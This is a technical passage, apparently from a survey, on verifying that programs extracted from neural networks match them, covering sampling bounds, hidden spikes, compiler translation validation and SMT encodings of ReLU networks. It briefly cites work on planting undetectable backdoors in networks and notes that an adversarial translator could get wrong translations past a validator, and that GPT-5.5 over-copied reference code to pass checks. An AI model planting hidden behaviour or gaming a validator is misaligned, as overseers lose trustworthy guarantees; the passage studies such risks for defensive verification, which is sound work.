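Suppose a collision avoidance program is proved to score "turn left" at least 0.5 above "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. If ε is 0.2, the network will never prefer "clear of conflict" in that situation. If ε is 0.3, the proof no longer guarantees this, and a closer translation or a proof of a wider margin is needed. Similarly, to show that a single network output never exceeds b, it is enough to prove that the program's output never exceeds b − ε.

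The rule also works when the margin is in the network instead of the program, so we can calculate how close a translation must be where the network is confident. Classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to its score. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the top class has probability c or more, its raw score leads every other score by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). For c = 0.9, the lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. Any program whose raw scores are within 1.09 of the network's will therefore pick the same class whenever the network is at least 90% confident.

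Theorems about long runs are harder to carry over. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) relies on the fact that in a deterministic game, two players who agree on every decision pass through the same states, so a theorem about whole games that holds for one also holds for the other. If the players agree only approximately, a small difference in one action changes the next input, and the differences may grow. ε-equivalence at each step is not enough without a limit on that growth.

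### What does not carry over

A theorem about the program may not hold for the network on inputs outside D. A student named Alex, who solved Jane Street's puzzle, discovered that its network computes the wrong MD5 hash for texts longer than 32 characters, which its builders hadn't known. A theorem about longer texts that is true of an MD5 program could therefore be false of this network, even if the two agreed on every text of 32 characters or fewer.

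Claims about how a network reaches its answers don't carry over either, because all the relations above compare only outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare the result with the sequence 1 to 10. The other two count, using the fact that a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 must contain a duplicate if any number is missing. A proof that one of the sorting networks gives the right answers would apply to any other network that gives the same answers, but a proof that it sorts the list would not apply to the two that count.

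"Changing an applicant's sex never changes the loan decision" is a claim about outputs. If it holds for a program that makes the same decisions as the network, it also holds for the network, provided D contains both versions of each applicant. "The network never infers the applicant's sex" is a claim about internal computation, and a program with identical outputs can't establish it, because the network might infer the applicant's sex and then ignore it.

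### What agreeing samples establish

The cheapest way to look for disagreements is to run the network and the program on the same inputs. Let r be the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from P. The probability that they agree on all of n independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ʳⁿ. If r were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be below δ. A tester who finds no disagreement can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

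r ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. The decompiled programs matched Astra's network on 49,189 Breakout states, which gives a bound of about 6 in 100,000.

That figure holds only if the samples are independent, and states from the same game are not. Successive states differ only by a move or so, and in a deterministic game the starting conditions and the player fix all the later states, so a thousand states from one such game count as a single sample. If 49,189 states came from 100 games, a careful tester would count 100 samples and could conclude only that at most 3% of games contain a disagreement.

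The tester also has to draw the samples after the program is final. A translator that can keep revising its program against the same samples will eventually pass, even if the program is wrong on other inputs. If the translator submits k candidates and the tester keeps one that passes, the bound weakens to ln(k/δ)/n. Hong and colleagues draw fresh samples for each new candidate, but the allowance δ still has to cover all the rounds together.

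Even a valid bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If some inputs are up to 1,000 times as common in use as in testing, a disagreement rate of 6 in 100,000 could become 6%. If an attacker chooses the inputs, the rate measured in testing puts no limit on the rate in use.

A low disagreement rate can also be misleading when a system handles many inputs. A rate of 6 in 100,000 means 60 disagreements a day for a network that receives a million inputs daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make improbable outputs eventually certain, and treats plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that n samples almost always contain no instance of an event much rarer than 1 in n, so they cannot distinguish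 a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The 2026 work on rare events improves on plain sampling by breaking a rare event into stages and multiplying their probabilities. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give 10⁻⁹. But the method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to triggering the event, and the result is an estimate.

Testers can also search deliberately for disagreements between a network and its translation. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted finite automata, which are simple state machines, from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. Their search groups the network's hidden states into a rough state machine and compares it with the proposed automaton. Wherever the two differ, it runs the network to see which is right.

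One of Weiss and colleagues' networks recognised simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In under two seconds, their directed search found that the network also accepts "25.net", which is not an email address. Random sampling found no new disagreement between the network and the automaton in 400 seconds. Such networks are hard to test at random because they reject almost every string, so a crude automaton that does the same will nearly always agree with them. On a network that recognises balanced brackets, random sampling produced an automaton that could handle brackets nested 2 deep, while the directed search produced one that could handle a depth of 8. Weiss and colleagues point out that the network and the automaton may still differ even when the directed search finds no more disagreements.

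### A spike between the samples

A one-input network shows how a large error can escape a respectable number of tests. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 1000[ReLU(x − 0.700) − 2ReLU(x − 0.701) + ReLU(x − 0.702)]

and suppose a translator describes it as p(x) = x on the domain from 0 to 1. Below 0.700 all three terms in the bracket are zero, so the translation is exact. Between 0.700 and 0.701 only the first term is active, and multiplied by 1000 it climbs from 0 to 1. The second term then pulls the total back down to 0 at 0.702, and beyond that point the three terms cancel. The network and the program therefore agree everywhere except on a spike 0.002 wide, at the top of which f(0.701) = 1.701 and p(0.701) = 0.701.

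The gap exceeds 0.1 only between 0.7001 and 0.7019, which is 0.0018 of the domain. The probability that 1,000 uniform random samples all miss this stretch is

(1 − 0.0018)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.165,

or about one in six. The sampling bound is not at fault. After 1,000 clean samples it allows a disagreement rate of up to 0.003, and the true rate for gaps above 0.1 is 0.0018. But it limits only how often the two disagree, and says nothing about how badly. Testing at regular intervals of 0.01 would be worse, since f and p agree exactly at every one of those points.

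The spike also means that a theorem a user might well want, that the output always rises when the input rises, is true of the program but false of the network. The network's output falls from 1.701 to 0.702 as the input goes from 0.701 to 0.702. Even where the two outputs are close in value, their slopes may not be similar.

With one input, a tester can rule out spikes if they know how fast the difference between f and p can change. Here it never changes faster than 1,000 per unit of x. If the tester checks points 0.0001 apart, every input is within 0.00005 of a tested point, so the difference at any input is at most 0.05 larger than at the nearest tested point. About 10,000 tests then amount to a proof. For a network with ten inputs, a grid with the same spacing would need about 10⁴⁰ points.

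Random sampling fares no better as inputs are added. Let t(x) be the spike on its own, with height 1 at 0.701. For d inputs, the expression

ReLU(t(x₁) + … + t(x_d) − (d − 1))

reaches 1 when every input is 0.701, and is zero as soon as any input is outside its spike. It exceeds 0.1 on a fraction 0.0018ᵈ/d! of the domain. For two inputs that is about 1.6 in a million, and for three about 1 in a billion. To have a 95% chance of hitting this region with ten inputs, a tester would need about 3 × 10³⁴ samples. The network needs only three ReLU units per input and one more to hide it.

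Jane Street's puzzle uses the same construction. For each of the hash's 16 bytes v and the matching stored byte x, the network computes

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 if the bytes are equal and 0 otherwise. It adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all 16 bytes match. A translator that simply wrote "return 0" would agree with this network on practically any random sample. Alex found the text that triggers it by recognising MD5 from the network's structure and then trying pairs of English words, as the puzzle's hints suggested.

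### Choosing the domain

The domain has to include every input that the theorem's precondition allows. The simplest choice is to give each input variable a lower and an upper limit, which Eleftheriadis and colleagues write as a list of inequalities. A checker can use these limits easily, but they may allow far too many inputs. If every pixel of an image can have any brightness, almost all of the images in the domain look like static. A program that agrees with the network on every real photograph could still fail the check by disagreeing on the static.

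Earlier work on comparing networks often used small regions around known examples, which are easier to verify. Teuber and colleagues doubt that such regions make a useful specification. The regions cover so little of the input space that a new photograph will usually fall outside all of them. Teuber and colleagues instead compare networks on the inputs where the original network is confident, which can be a much larger set. This approach depends on the network's confidence being meaningful, and if the network is never confident, the check passes trivially.

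For a game or a controller, the natural domain is the set of states that can occur. The choice of domain can determine whether a translation is accepted, as it did for the Breakout network written by Claude Opus 5.5. Someone then has to prove that the domain contains every state that can occur, by showing that it includes the starting states and that no permitted step leads out of it. A change to the rules of the game can invalidate that proof even if the network and the program stay the same.

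Language models are the hardest case. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long. Random sampling doesn't help much. A particular three-token sequence appears in about 6 of every 10¹⁴ random ten-token strings, so a tester would need about 50 trillion strings for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Nearly all of those strings would be gibberish. Restricting the domain to ordinary English would exclude the gibberish, but nobody has a formula for ordinary English, just as nobody has one for pictures of dogs.

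Choosing tests more cleverly cannot solve the problem in general either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that nobody can feasibly find by testing.

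## Translation validation, or checking each output instead of the translator

Engineers who prove a theorem about a program's source code but run the compiled version depend on the compiler, much as a guarantee about a network depends on the learned translator. According to *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025), makers of safety-critical software often keep one compiler version for the whole life of a product. That version isn't necessarily correct, but the engineers know its faults and how to work around them.

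### Proving the compiler or checking its output

A stronger remedy is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. An early version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, and about three quarters of those lines were the correctness proof. The proof applies to every program CompCert compiles but not to other compilers, and each new optimisation needs a new proof. Most compilers are much larger and change all the time. The parts of the LLVM compiler that produce machine code contain about a million lines of C++.

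In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct, and called this translation validation. After every run of the compiler, a separate program, the *validator*, compares the output with the input and tries to prove that they agree. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* (Zuck, Pnueli and Leviathan, 2001) reports that an early tool checked translations of about 10,000 lines of source code in about 10 minutes. The tool could handle only programs with a single outer loop, and only a few simple optimisations.

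Checking each output is the only realistic option for a learned translator, because proving that a trained model always translates correctly would mean verifying a network that is often far larger than the ones it translates.

### How a validator works

A validator needs an exact semantics for both languages, which means rules for how each instruction changes the variables and which instruction comes next. Zuck and colleagues use these rules to turn each program into a state machine, where each state records the value of every variable and the current position in the program.

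The validator then pairs positions in the output program with positions in the source program, and writes down how the variables correspond at each pair. For instance, the source variable i might be in register 0. For every step that the output program can take from one paired position to the next, the validator forms a *verification condition*. If s and t are states of the source and the output program, the condition is:

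if s matches t, and t can step to t′, then s can step to some s′ that matches t′.

If the programs start in matching states and all the conditions hold, then by induction they still match when the output program stops, for any input and any number of steps. The validator can check the conditions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that make a condition false. If it proves that there are none, the condition holds.

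Three lines of code are enough to show the difference between a good and a bad optimisation. Compilers often reorder instructions so that the processor can carry out several at once:

| Original | Correct reordering | Incorrect reordering |
|---|---|---|
| a := x + y | a := x + y | x := 5 |
| x := 5 | b := a + a | a := x + y |
| b := a + a | x := 5 | b := a + a |

Let x₀ and y₀ be the starting values of x and y. The validator runs each version on these symbols instead of on numbers, a technique called symbolic execution. The original ends with a = x₀ + y₀, x = 5 and b = (x₀ + y₀) + (x₀ + y₀). The correct reordering ends with the same expressions. The incorrect one ends with a = 5 + y₀, so the validator would have to prove that x₀ + y₀ = 5 + y₀ for all starting values. A solver will refute this with a counterexample such as x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 0, whereas a test that started with x = 5 would have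 shown no difference.

A validator that compares only final values can miss a crash. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, give the example of replacing `x := 1` with `x := x / 0` followed by `x := 1`. The last assignment sets x to 1 in both versions, but the second version crashes before reaching it. Their validator therefore also lists every operation each version performs, and rejects the new version if it performs an operation that the old one doesn't.

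#### Loops

Symbolic execution of a loop might never end, so the validator needs a relation that holds on every pass. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, works through a loop that stores the value g·i + 3 at position i of an array, for i from 0 to n − 1. Multiplication can be slow, so the compiler replaces it with a running total r, which starts at 3 and grows by g on each pass. The relation is

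r = g·i + 3.

The relation r = g·i + 3 holds at the start, when i = 0 and r = 3. If it holds on one pass, it also holds on the next, because r + g = g·i + 3 + g = g·(i + 1) + 3. Both loops stop at the same i, so they store the same values for every n.

This argument assumes that storing a value in the array never overwrites g. That assumption can fail in C, where a program can write past the end of an array. The compiler ignores this possibility because the C standard leaves the behaviour of such programs undefined, and Necula's validator ignores it too. A validator's verdict can be wrong if its account of either language is wrong, so that account is part of the trusted base.

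The relation itself does not need to be trusted, because the validator checks that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A wrong relation can make the validator reject a correct translation, but not accept an incorrect one. The compiler can supply the relation as a hint, or the validator can infer it, as Necula's does by comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation.

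### An unreliable translator with a reliable check

Tristan and Leroy point out that translation validation can give as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler if somebody proves the validator correct. Let C be any translator and V a validator, and let s ≈ t mean that t is an acceptable translation of s, in whatever sense the user has chosen. Suppose that for all s and t,

if V accepts (s, t), then s ≈ t.

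We can build a new translator, C*, which runs C on s to get t and then runs V on the pair. C* returns t if V accepts and reports an error otherwise.

**Theorem.** If C* returns t when given s, then s ≈ t.

**Proof.** C* returns t only when V accepts (s, t), and by assumption s ≈ t whenever V accepts (s, t).

Tristan and Leroy call the theorem trivial. Its proof uses no property of C, so the translator can be written in any language, rely on heuristics, occasionally fail to stop, or use randomised methods that are usually but not always right. This is a fair description of a learned translator. The same proof applies to a language model that reads weights if s is a source network, t is an extracted program, and ≈ stands for ε-equivalence on a domain. But a C* that reports an error every time also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the translator is useful.

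CompCert uses this idea when it assigns variables to registers. A processor has few registers, and two variables in use at the same time cannot share one. A good assignment is hard to find, and the heuristic that finds it is hard to prove correct, so CompCert leaves the search to unverified code and checks the result with a small verified program. That program mostly confirms that no two conflicting variables share a register.

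The theorem depends on the proof that the validator V is correct, since an unverified validator might have a bug that matches one in the compiler. Tristan and Leroy note that validators are also hard to test, because correct translations are plentiful but a thorough set of wrong ones is hard to assemble. They proved two validators correct in Coq, both for optimisations that reorder instructions, which took one person-year and about 11,000 lines. The validators caught every error the researchers had planted in the optimisers and one they had made by accident.

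Validation usually took about as long as the optimisation, but on a program for AES encryption it took ten times as long or more. One likely reason is that the validator compares expressions written out in full. After the instructions r₁ := r₀ + r₀, r₂ := r₁ + r₁ and so on, the expression for rₙ contains 2ⁿ copies of r₀, or about a billion when n is 30. Storing each repeated part once would avoid this growth.

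A year later, Tristan and Leroy (2009), in *Verified validation of Lazy Code Motion*, proved a validator correct for an optimisation that moves computations across loops. The validator must check that the compiler never moves a computation that might fail ahead of a loop that might run forever, because the new program could then crash on a computation that the original might never have reached.

### Correct translations that the validator rejects

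Suppose the compiler also replaces `b := a + a` with `b := 2 × a`. The result is correct, but Tristan and Leroy's validators would reject it because they compare expressions only by their form. Necula's validator applies some rules of arithmetic, such as x + y = y + x, so it accepts more. It handled most of the optimisations that the GCC compiler performed within single functions, on programs as large as the Linux kernel, and made compilation four times slower. It rarely raised false alarms for most optimisations, but for some it did so on about 10% of functions.

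Better rules reduce false alarms, but no validator for general programs can be free of both false alarms and wrong acceptances. Suppose P is any program that needs no input. Let A be a program that, given a number n, runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has stopped and 0 otherwise. Let Z be a program that always returns 0. Both A and Z finish on every input, and they are equivalent exactly if P never stops. A validator that always gave the right answer could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

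The argument depends on n having no upper limit. A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations, and so does an extracted program without loops. If both use only sums, comparisons and ReLUs over real numbers, an algorithm can decide whether they agree. Wrong rejections would then come from running out of time or memory, a practical limit that better solvers can reduce. Recurrent networks read inputs of any length, so their translations can also face the theoretical limit.

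In practice, engineers tailor a validator to the changes that one compiler makes. Tristan and Leroy believe, but have not proved, that their validators accept every correct reordering of the kind they were designed for. Changes that rearrange loops are the hardest to validate. If the source adds up a table row by row and the output adds it up column by column, the two programs visit the entries in a different order and have no matching states between the start and the end. Zuck and colleagues handle such cases with special rules. Roughly, one rule requires that both loops do the same pieces of work, and that any two pieces whose order is swapped give the same result either way.

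### Validators for LLVM

Berger and colleagues built arm-tv, which checks the machine code that LLVM produces for 64-bit ARM processors. It first converts the machine code back into LLVM's intermediate language, a stage between source code and machine code. Alive2, an existing validator for that language, then uses an SMT solver to compare the result with the original intermediate code. If they don't agree, arm-tv gives an input that shows the difference.

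The tool has found 45 previously unknown bugs, most of which LLVM's developers have since fixed. One concerned an instruction that replaces one of 16 bytes. LLVM turned it into an instruction that writes a byte at a given distance from the first of the 16. This is correct for positions 0 to 15, but larger numbers overwrite unrelated memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, since someone would have to test an invalid position and then notice the damage elsewhere.

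In this example, LLVM's rules allow the source program to produce a meaningless value when the position is invalid, but not to change other memory. The compiler may choose any permitted behaviour, so validators for LLVM check *refinement*, meaning that the output program does only what the source program allows. Programs extracted from a network need the reverse check, because the network is what runs and the theorem is about the program. The network must do only what the program allows, which is the one-sided relation N(x) ∈ M(x), so anyone adapting a compiler validator would have to swap its two inputs.

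Berger and colleagues tested arm-tv with a limit of 10 minutes per function. It ran out of time on 3.1% of 232,981 functions from LLVM's own tests and on 40% of 87,738 functions from a standard set of real programs. The functions from real programs are larger and make heavy use of pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. Neural networks have little need of pointers, so the 40% timeout rate reflects features of C more than the prospects for networks.

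Loops are a more serious limitation. Alive2 unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and checks only those passes. If the programs first differ on a later pass, Alive2 accepts a wrong translation. Such a check is good enough for finding bugs, but the theorem about C* needs a validator that never accepts a wrong translation.

The validator's semantics can also contain mistakes. Berger and colleagues wrote 8,100 lines by hand to describe what roughly 1,400 ARM instructions do, and testing revealed numerous errors. A version they derived automatically from ARM's own machine-readable specification had very few. A typical network uses far fewer and simpler operations, so this part of a validator for networks should be easier to get right.

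### Compilers for neural networks

Machine-learning compilers turn a network's operations on large arrays of numbers into fast code for a particular chip. Many of them use MLIR, a framework from the LLVM project. Researchers have built a validator for MLIR that avoids most of the computation needed to reason about floating-point arithmetic.

Suppose the compiler replaces a + b with b + a. The validator can check this without modeling how a chip adds two numbers. It treats addition as an unknown function and assumes only that the order of its inputs doesn't matter. If the two programs agree for every function with this property, they agree for real addition too. At most four different numbers can appear in this example, so the validator can represent each with two bits instead of 32. On a set of small test cases, the method was 13.6 times as fast as exact floating-point reasoning. Its drawback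 is more false alarms, because the validator can reject a correct translation that relies on a property of addition it left out.

The validator proved 433 of the 2,467 pairs of functions in MLIR's own tests. Eight pairs timed out, eight failed, and most of the rest were presumably beyond what the tool supports. One of the errors it revealed was that MLIR simplified x + 0.0 to x, which is wrong when x is floating-point negative zero, because −0.0 + 0.0 is 0.0. The validator also checked the compilation of a complete text classifier, after its developers split the classifier into functions of about ten instructions each.

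#### Two versions of one language model

A language model often has several implementations, such as a reference version in Hugging Face's Transformers library and a faster one in vLLM for serving many users. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for checking whether two such versions compute the same function.

Emerge represents each version as a computation graph, in which every node is an input, a set of weights or an operation. It first matches the inputs and weights, comparing the numbers to detect cases where one version stores a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. It then works forward using the rule that if a and b are equal, then f(a) and f(b) are equal for any operation f. This means Emerge doesn't need a solver when both versions apply the same operation to matched inputs.

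Checking takes little compute when a translation keeps the computation graph, because the validator needs only one small argument per operation. These arguments don't depend on the values of the weights or on how many different inputs the model could receive. Emerge took 11 seconds on a small GPT-2 model and just under six minutes on a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. The exact step in Huang and colleagues' decompiler is also a sequence of algebraic rewrites, apart from its treatment of layer normalisation, so a validator could check it in a similar way.

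Where the graphs differ, Emerge runs both versions and looks for nodes with nearly equal values. It then proposes a general rule to explain the match. For example, GPT-2 uses an operation called `addmm` in one version and `linear` in the other, and the two give the same result once one matrix is transposed. Emerge tries to prove each rule with an SMT solver, but uses random tests instead if the rule involves operations whose inner workings it can't analyse.

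Across five models, Emerge used 86 rules, of which it proved 64 and only tested 22. The tested rules include those for attention, which vLLM computes in a single optimised step. An "equivalent" verdict from Emerge therefore depends partly on tests and could be wrong if a tested rule fails on a rare input. Emerge still detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, including a GPT-2 setting that some configurations silently ignored. Two of the bugs it missed were in code that the test inputs never reached.

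### Learned translators of ordinary code

#### Neural decompilers

A neural decompiler is a trained model that turns machine code back into readable C. It can restore sensible variable names and structure that compilation destroys, but it can also get the program wrong. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) validates the model's C code by comparing it with a conventional decompiler's output, which is hard to read but more reliable. The conventional decompiler also makes mistakes, so it becomes part of the trusted base.

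Faultless runs both functions symbolically and tries to match their function calls and loops. It assumes that two versions of the same algorithm have the same arrangement of loops, and uses induction to prove that matched loops do the same thing on every pass. In one test, Dramko and colleagues used it to compare original code with conventionally decompiled code, which should be equivalent. It proved 51% of the pairs equivalent when the compiler had not optimised the code, and 43–45% when it had. About one comparison in six crashed. Of 30 rejections the team examined, 17 had mundane causes such as bugs in Faultless or the dataset, so the success rate could rise.

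Dramko and colleagues also compared Faultless with unit tests on 881 translations by a neural decompiler, and report that it wrongly accepted less than 1% of them. But most of the translations were correct. The tests exposed 106 wrong ones, and Faultless accepted 5 of these, or about 5%. This second rate matters more to someone who relies on the validator to stop bad translations, and it would probably be higher if the translator were trying to get a wrong translation accepted.

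The team then had Faultless check translations by GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. For unoptimised code, Faultless accepted 73.5% at the first attempt. When the team told GPT-5.5 why a translation had been rejected and let it try again up to three times, the share rose to 92.1%. For optimised code, asking the model to keep the loops as they were also helped. A sound validator can allow any number of retries, because each acceptance is a proof that the translation is correct. If a validator occasionally accepts wrong translations, as random tests do, each retry gives a wrong one another chance to pass.

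When GPT-5.5 retried after a rejection, it also often copied the conventional decompiler's code more closely than it had to, although most of the rejected translations that the team looked at were correct. This makes the translation easier to validate but less useful to read. A translator of weights would be under similar pressure, because the easiest translation to validate is one that restates every weight.

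#### Agents that rewrite programs and prove the result

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to make Lean programs run faster. An agent must write a replacement f′ for the original function f and prove that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. Lean's kernel checks the proof. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

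The agents produced faster versions of 156 out of 189 functions, with proofs. Half of these improvements were under 12%, but in some cases the agents replaced the whole algorithm. One function finds the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination, which takes exponential time. An agent rewrote it to build up a table of partial results, which made it more than 4,000 times as fast. A validator that pairs loops or steps would have found little to pair, since the table has no counterpart in the original. The agent had to find and prove a relation between the entries of the table and the results of the original search. So a translation can have a very different structure from its source and still be proved correct, if a person or program can find the right relation.

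Tests would have been a poor substitute. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the AI-written programs for graphics chips it examined, all of which had already passed an automated check.

They also applied the method to 17 applications written in C, C++, Go or Rust. Few real applications exist in Lean, so agents first translated the 17 into Lean, and the team compared each translation with the original by running both. The agents then made 92 improvements, each with a proof that the new Lean code equals the old. The match between the Lean translations and the original applications was tested but not proved.

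### What weights do not provide

All of these validators start from a source program divided into meaningful steps. The translation usually has recognisable counterparts for most of the program's named variables, loops and function calls, so the relation between the two is mainly a list of equations, such as "register 0 holds i". The steps in a network's formal model are multiplications, additions and ReLUs, and a short extracted program may have nothing that corresponds to any one of them.

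Sometimes a relation exists at a higher level, as with the four clusters of hidden states in Michaud and colleagues' network for adding binary numbers. Let c(k) be the centre of the cluster for combination k of output digit and carry, and say that the program's state k matches a hidden state h if h is within a distance ρ of c(k). The verification condition is then

if h is within ρ of c(k), then f(h, x) is within ρ of c(k′),

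where x is the next pair of bits, f is the network's update, and k′ is the program's next state. With four clusters and four possible pairs of bits, there are 16 such conditions. Suppose all of them hold, the starting state matches, and the network's output is correct everywhere in each cluster. The network then adds binary numbers of any length correctly, at least in exact arithmetic.

The conditions might also fail. Suppose each update can turn a distance d from the centre into 0.5d + 0.01. Then ρ = 0.02 works, because 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the update can instead turn d into 1.1d + 0.01, no ρ works, because the new limit is always larger than the old one. A state that starts exactly at a centre could then be more than 1 away after 26 bits, which might put it in the wrong cluster. The team can estimate where the clusters are from the hidden states it recorded, but a proof has to cover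 every point within ρ of each centre. The proof also has to use the actual weights, whereas Emerge can mostly ignore their values.

Many translations have no intermediate states to match. For instance, a program that returns the larger of two inputs has no variables corresponding to the three ReLU units in Bollig's second network. Only the inputs and final outputs can be matched, so a single verification condition has to cover the whole network.

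## Checking that a network and a program compute the same function

A validator can compare the network and the program as whole functions by searching for an input on which they disagree. With N, M, D and ε as before, the question is whether some x satisfies

x is in D and |N(x) − M(x)| > ε.

If a solver finds such an x, the translation is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running the network and the program on x. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the two are ε-equivalent on D. If the solver runs out of time, ε-equivalence is neither proved nor disproved, and the validator has to reject the translation.

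### Turning the comparison into a formula

Eleftheriadis and colleagues write the question as a formula for an SMT solver. Both sides share the same input variables. Each unit of the network gets a variable z for its weighted sum, which a linear equation determines, and a variable h for its output. The ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

A final condition requires the outputs to differ by more than ε. The formula is linear apart from the choices, and SMT solvers have decision procedures for formulas of this kind. Most of these solvers can't handle exponentials, which rules out functions such as softmax unless someone replaces them with piecewise linear versions.

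Mixed-integer solvers optimise a linear quantity while keeping some variables to whole numbers. For these, the choice has to take the form of inequalities. Suppose z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Let a be a variable that is either 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z and z can't be negative. If a = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h is zero and z can't be positive.

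The bounds l and u also show which units need the variable a. If l is at least zero, the unit is on for every input in the domain, and if u is at most zero, it is always off. In either case the unit is *stable*, and a linear equation describes it completely. Only an *unstable* unit, with l < 0 < u, needs a.

A program's branches have the same form. If the program returns A when c ≥ 0 and B otherwise, its result p satisfies

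(c ≥ 0 and p = A) or (c < 0 and p = B).

A loop with a fixed number of passes becomes that many copies of its body. Mixed-integer solvers don't accept strict inequalities like c < 0, so the solver encoding of the program allows either branch when c is zero. This can cause the check to reject a network that matches the program, but never to accept one that differs from it.

Branches also restrict which programs can be faithful, because they can make a program's output jump, while the output of a ReLU network is continuous. If a program's output jumps by more than 2ε somewhere inside the domain, no ReLU network can be within ε of it on both sides of the jump.

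Bollig's second network is small enough to check by hand. Let the program return x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise, and let both inputs be between 1 and 10. The network's three weighted sums then have these ranges:

| Weighted sum | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ | 0.13 | 11.2 |
| 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ | −9.27 | 9.27 |

Only the unit in the bottom row is unstable, and it switches exactly where the program branches, at x₁ = x₂. That leaves two cases. The network multiplies the three unit outputs by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and adds 0.07, so

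N − M = 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂, and

N − M = 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ if x₁ < x₂.

Both expressions are largest near (1, 1), at 0.0624, and smallest near (10, 10), at −0.006. The program is therefore ε-equivalent to the network on this domain for ε = 0.063.

### Solving the spike exactly

The same method finds the spike that 1,000 random samples had a one in six chance of missing. The network was

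f(x) = ReLU(x) + 1000[ReLU(x − 0.700) − 2ReLU(x − 0.701) + ReLU(x − 0.702)],

and the proposed translation was p(x) = x, for x between 0 and 1. The unit ReLU(x) is stable on this domain and cancels against p. The other three units are unstable, which makes eight combinations of on and off, but only four of them can occur. For example, no x is above 0.702 and below 0.700. In each of the four, the difference is linear:

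| Range of x | f(x) − p(x) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.700 to 0.701 | 1000(x − 0.700) | 1, at x = 0.701 |
| 0.701 to 0.702 | 1000(0.702 − x) | 1, at x = 0.701 |
| 0.702 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

With ε = 0.1, an SMT solver could return any x strictly between 0.7001 and 0.7019. A solver that maximises the difference returns x = 0.701, the top of the spike. The spike's width doesn't affect this calculation, because even a spike a million times narrower would have four linear pieces.

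Listing every piece is hopeless for a large network, so most verifiers begin with an approximation. They let a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle that contains the true graph of the ReLU and some extra points. The problem is now purely linear and much easier to solve, but the answer is only a bound. The bound is loose for the spike, allowing differences from about −419 to 419.

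The verifier can then split the problem on an unstable unit, treating "on" and "off" separately. Splitting on ReLU(x − 0.701) gives one problem with x ≤ 0.701 and another with x ≥ 0.701. In each, a second unit becomes stable and the range of the third shrinks. Solving the linear approximation again gives the exact range of differences, 0 to 1, in both halves. This procedure is called branch and bound. One split is enough here, but in general the tree of subproblems can grow exponentially. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes verifiers as relying heavily on heuristics to keep the tree small.

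### Why separate bounds fail

Many tools can bound the output of a single network, but bounding the network and the program separately and subtracting the ranges can overestimate how much they differ, because the ranges don't reflect that both functions receive the same input. For example, ReLU(x) and x are the same function on the domain from 0 to 1. Each has outputs between 0 and 1, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, although the true difference is 0.

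Dividing the domain into smaller pieces tightens the bound slowly. On a piece of width w, the separate output ranges of the network and the program still allow them to differ by up to w, so proving that they agree to within 0.01 takes 100 pieces with one input and 10²⁰ with ten.

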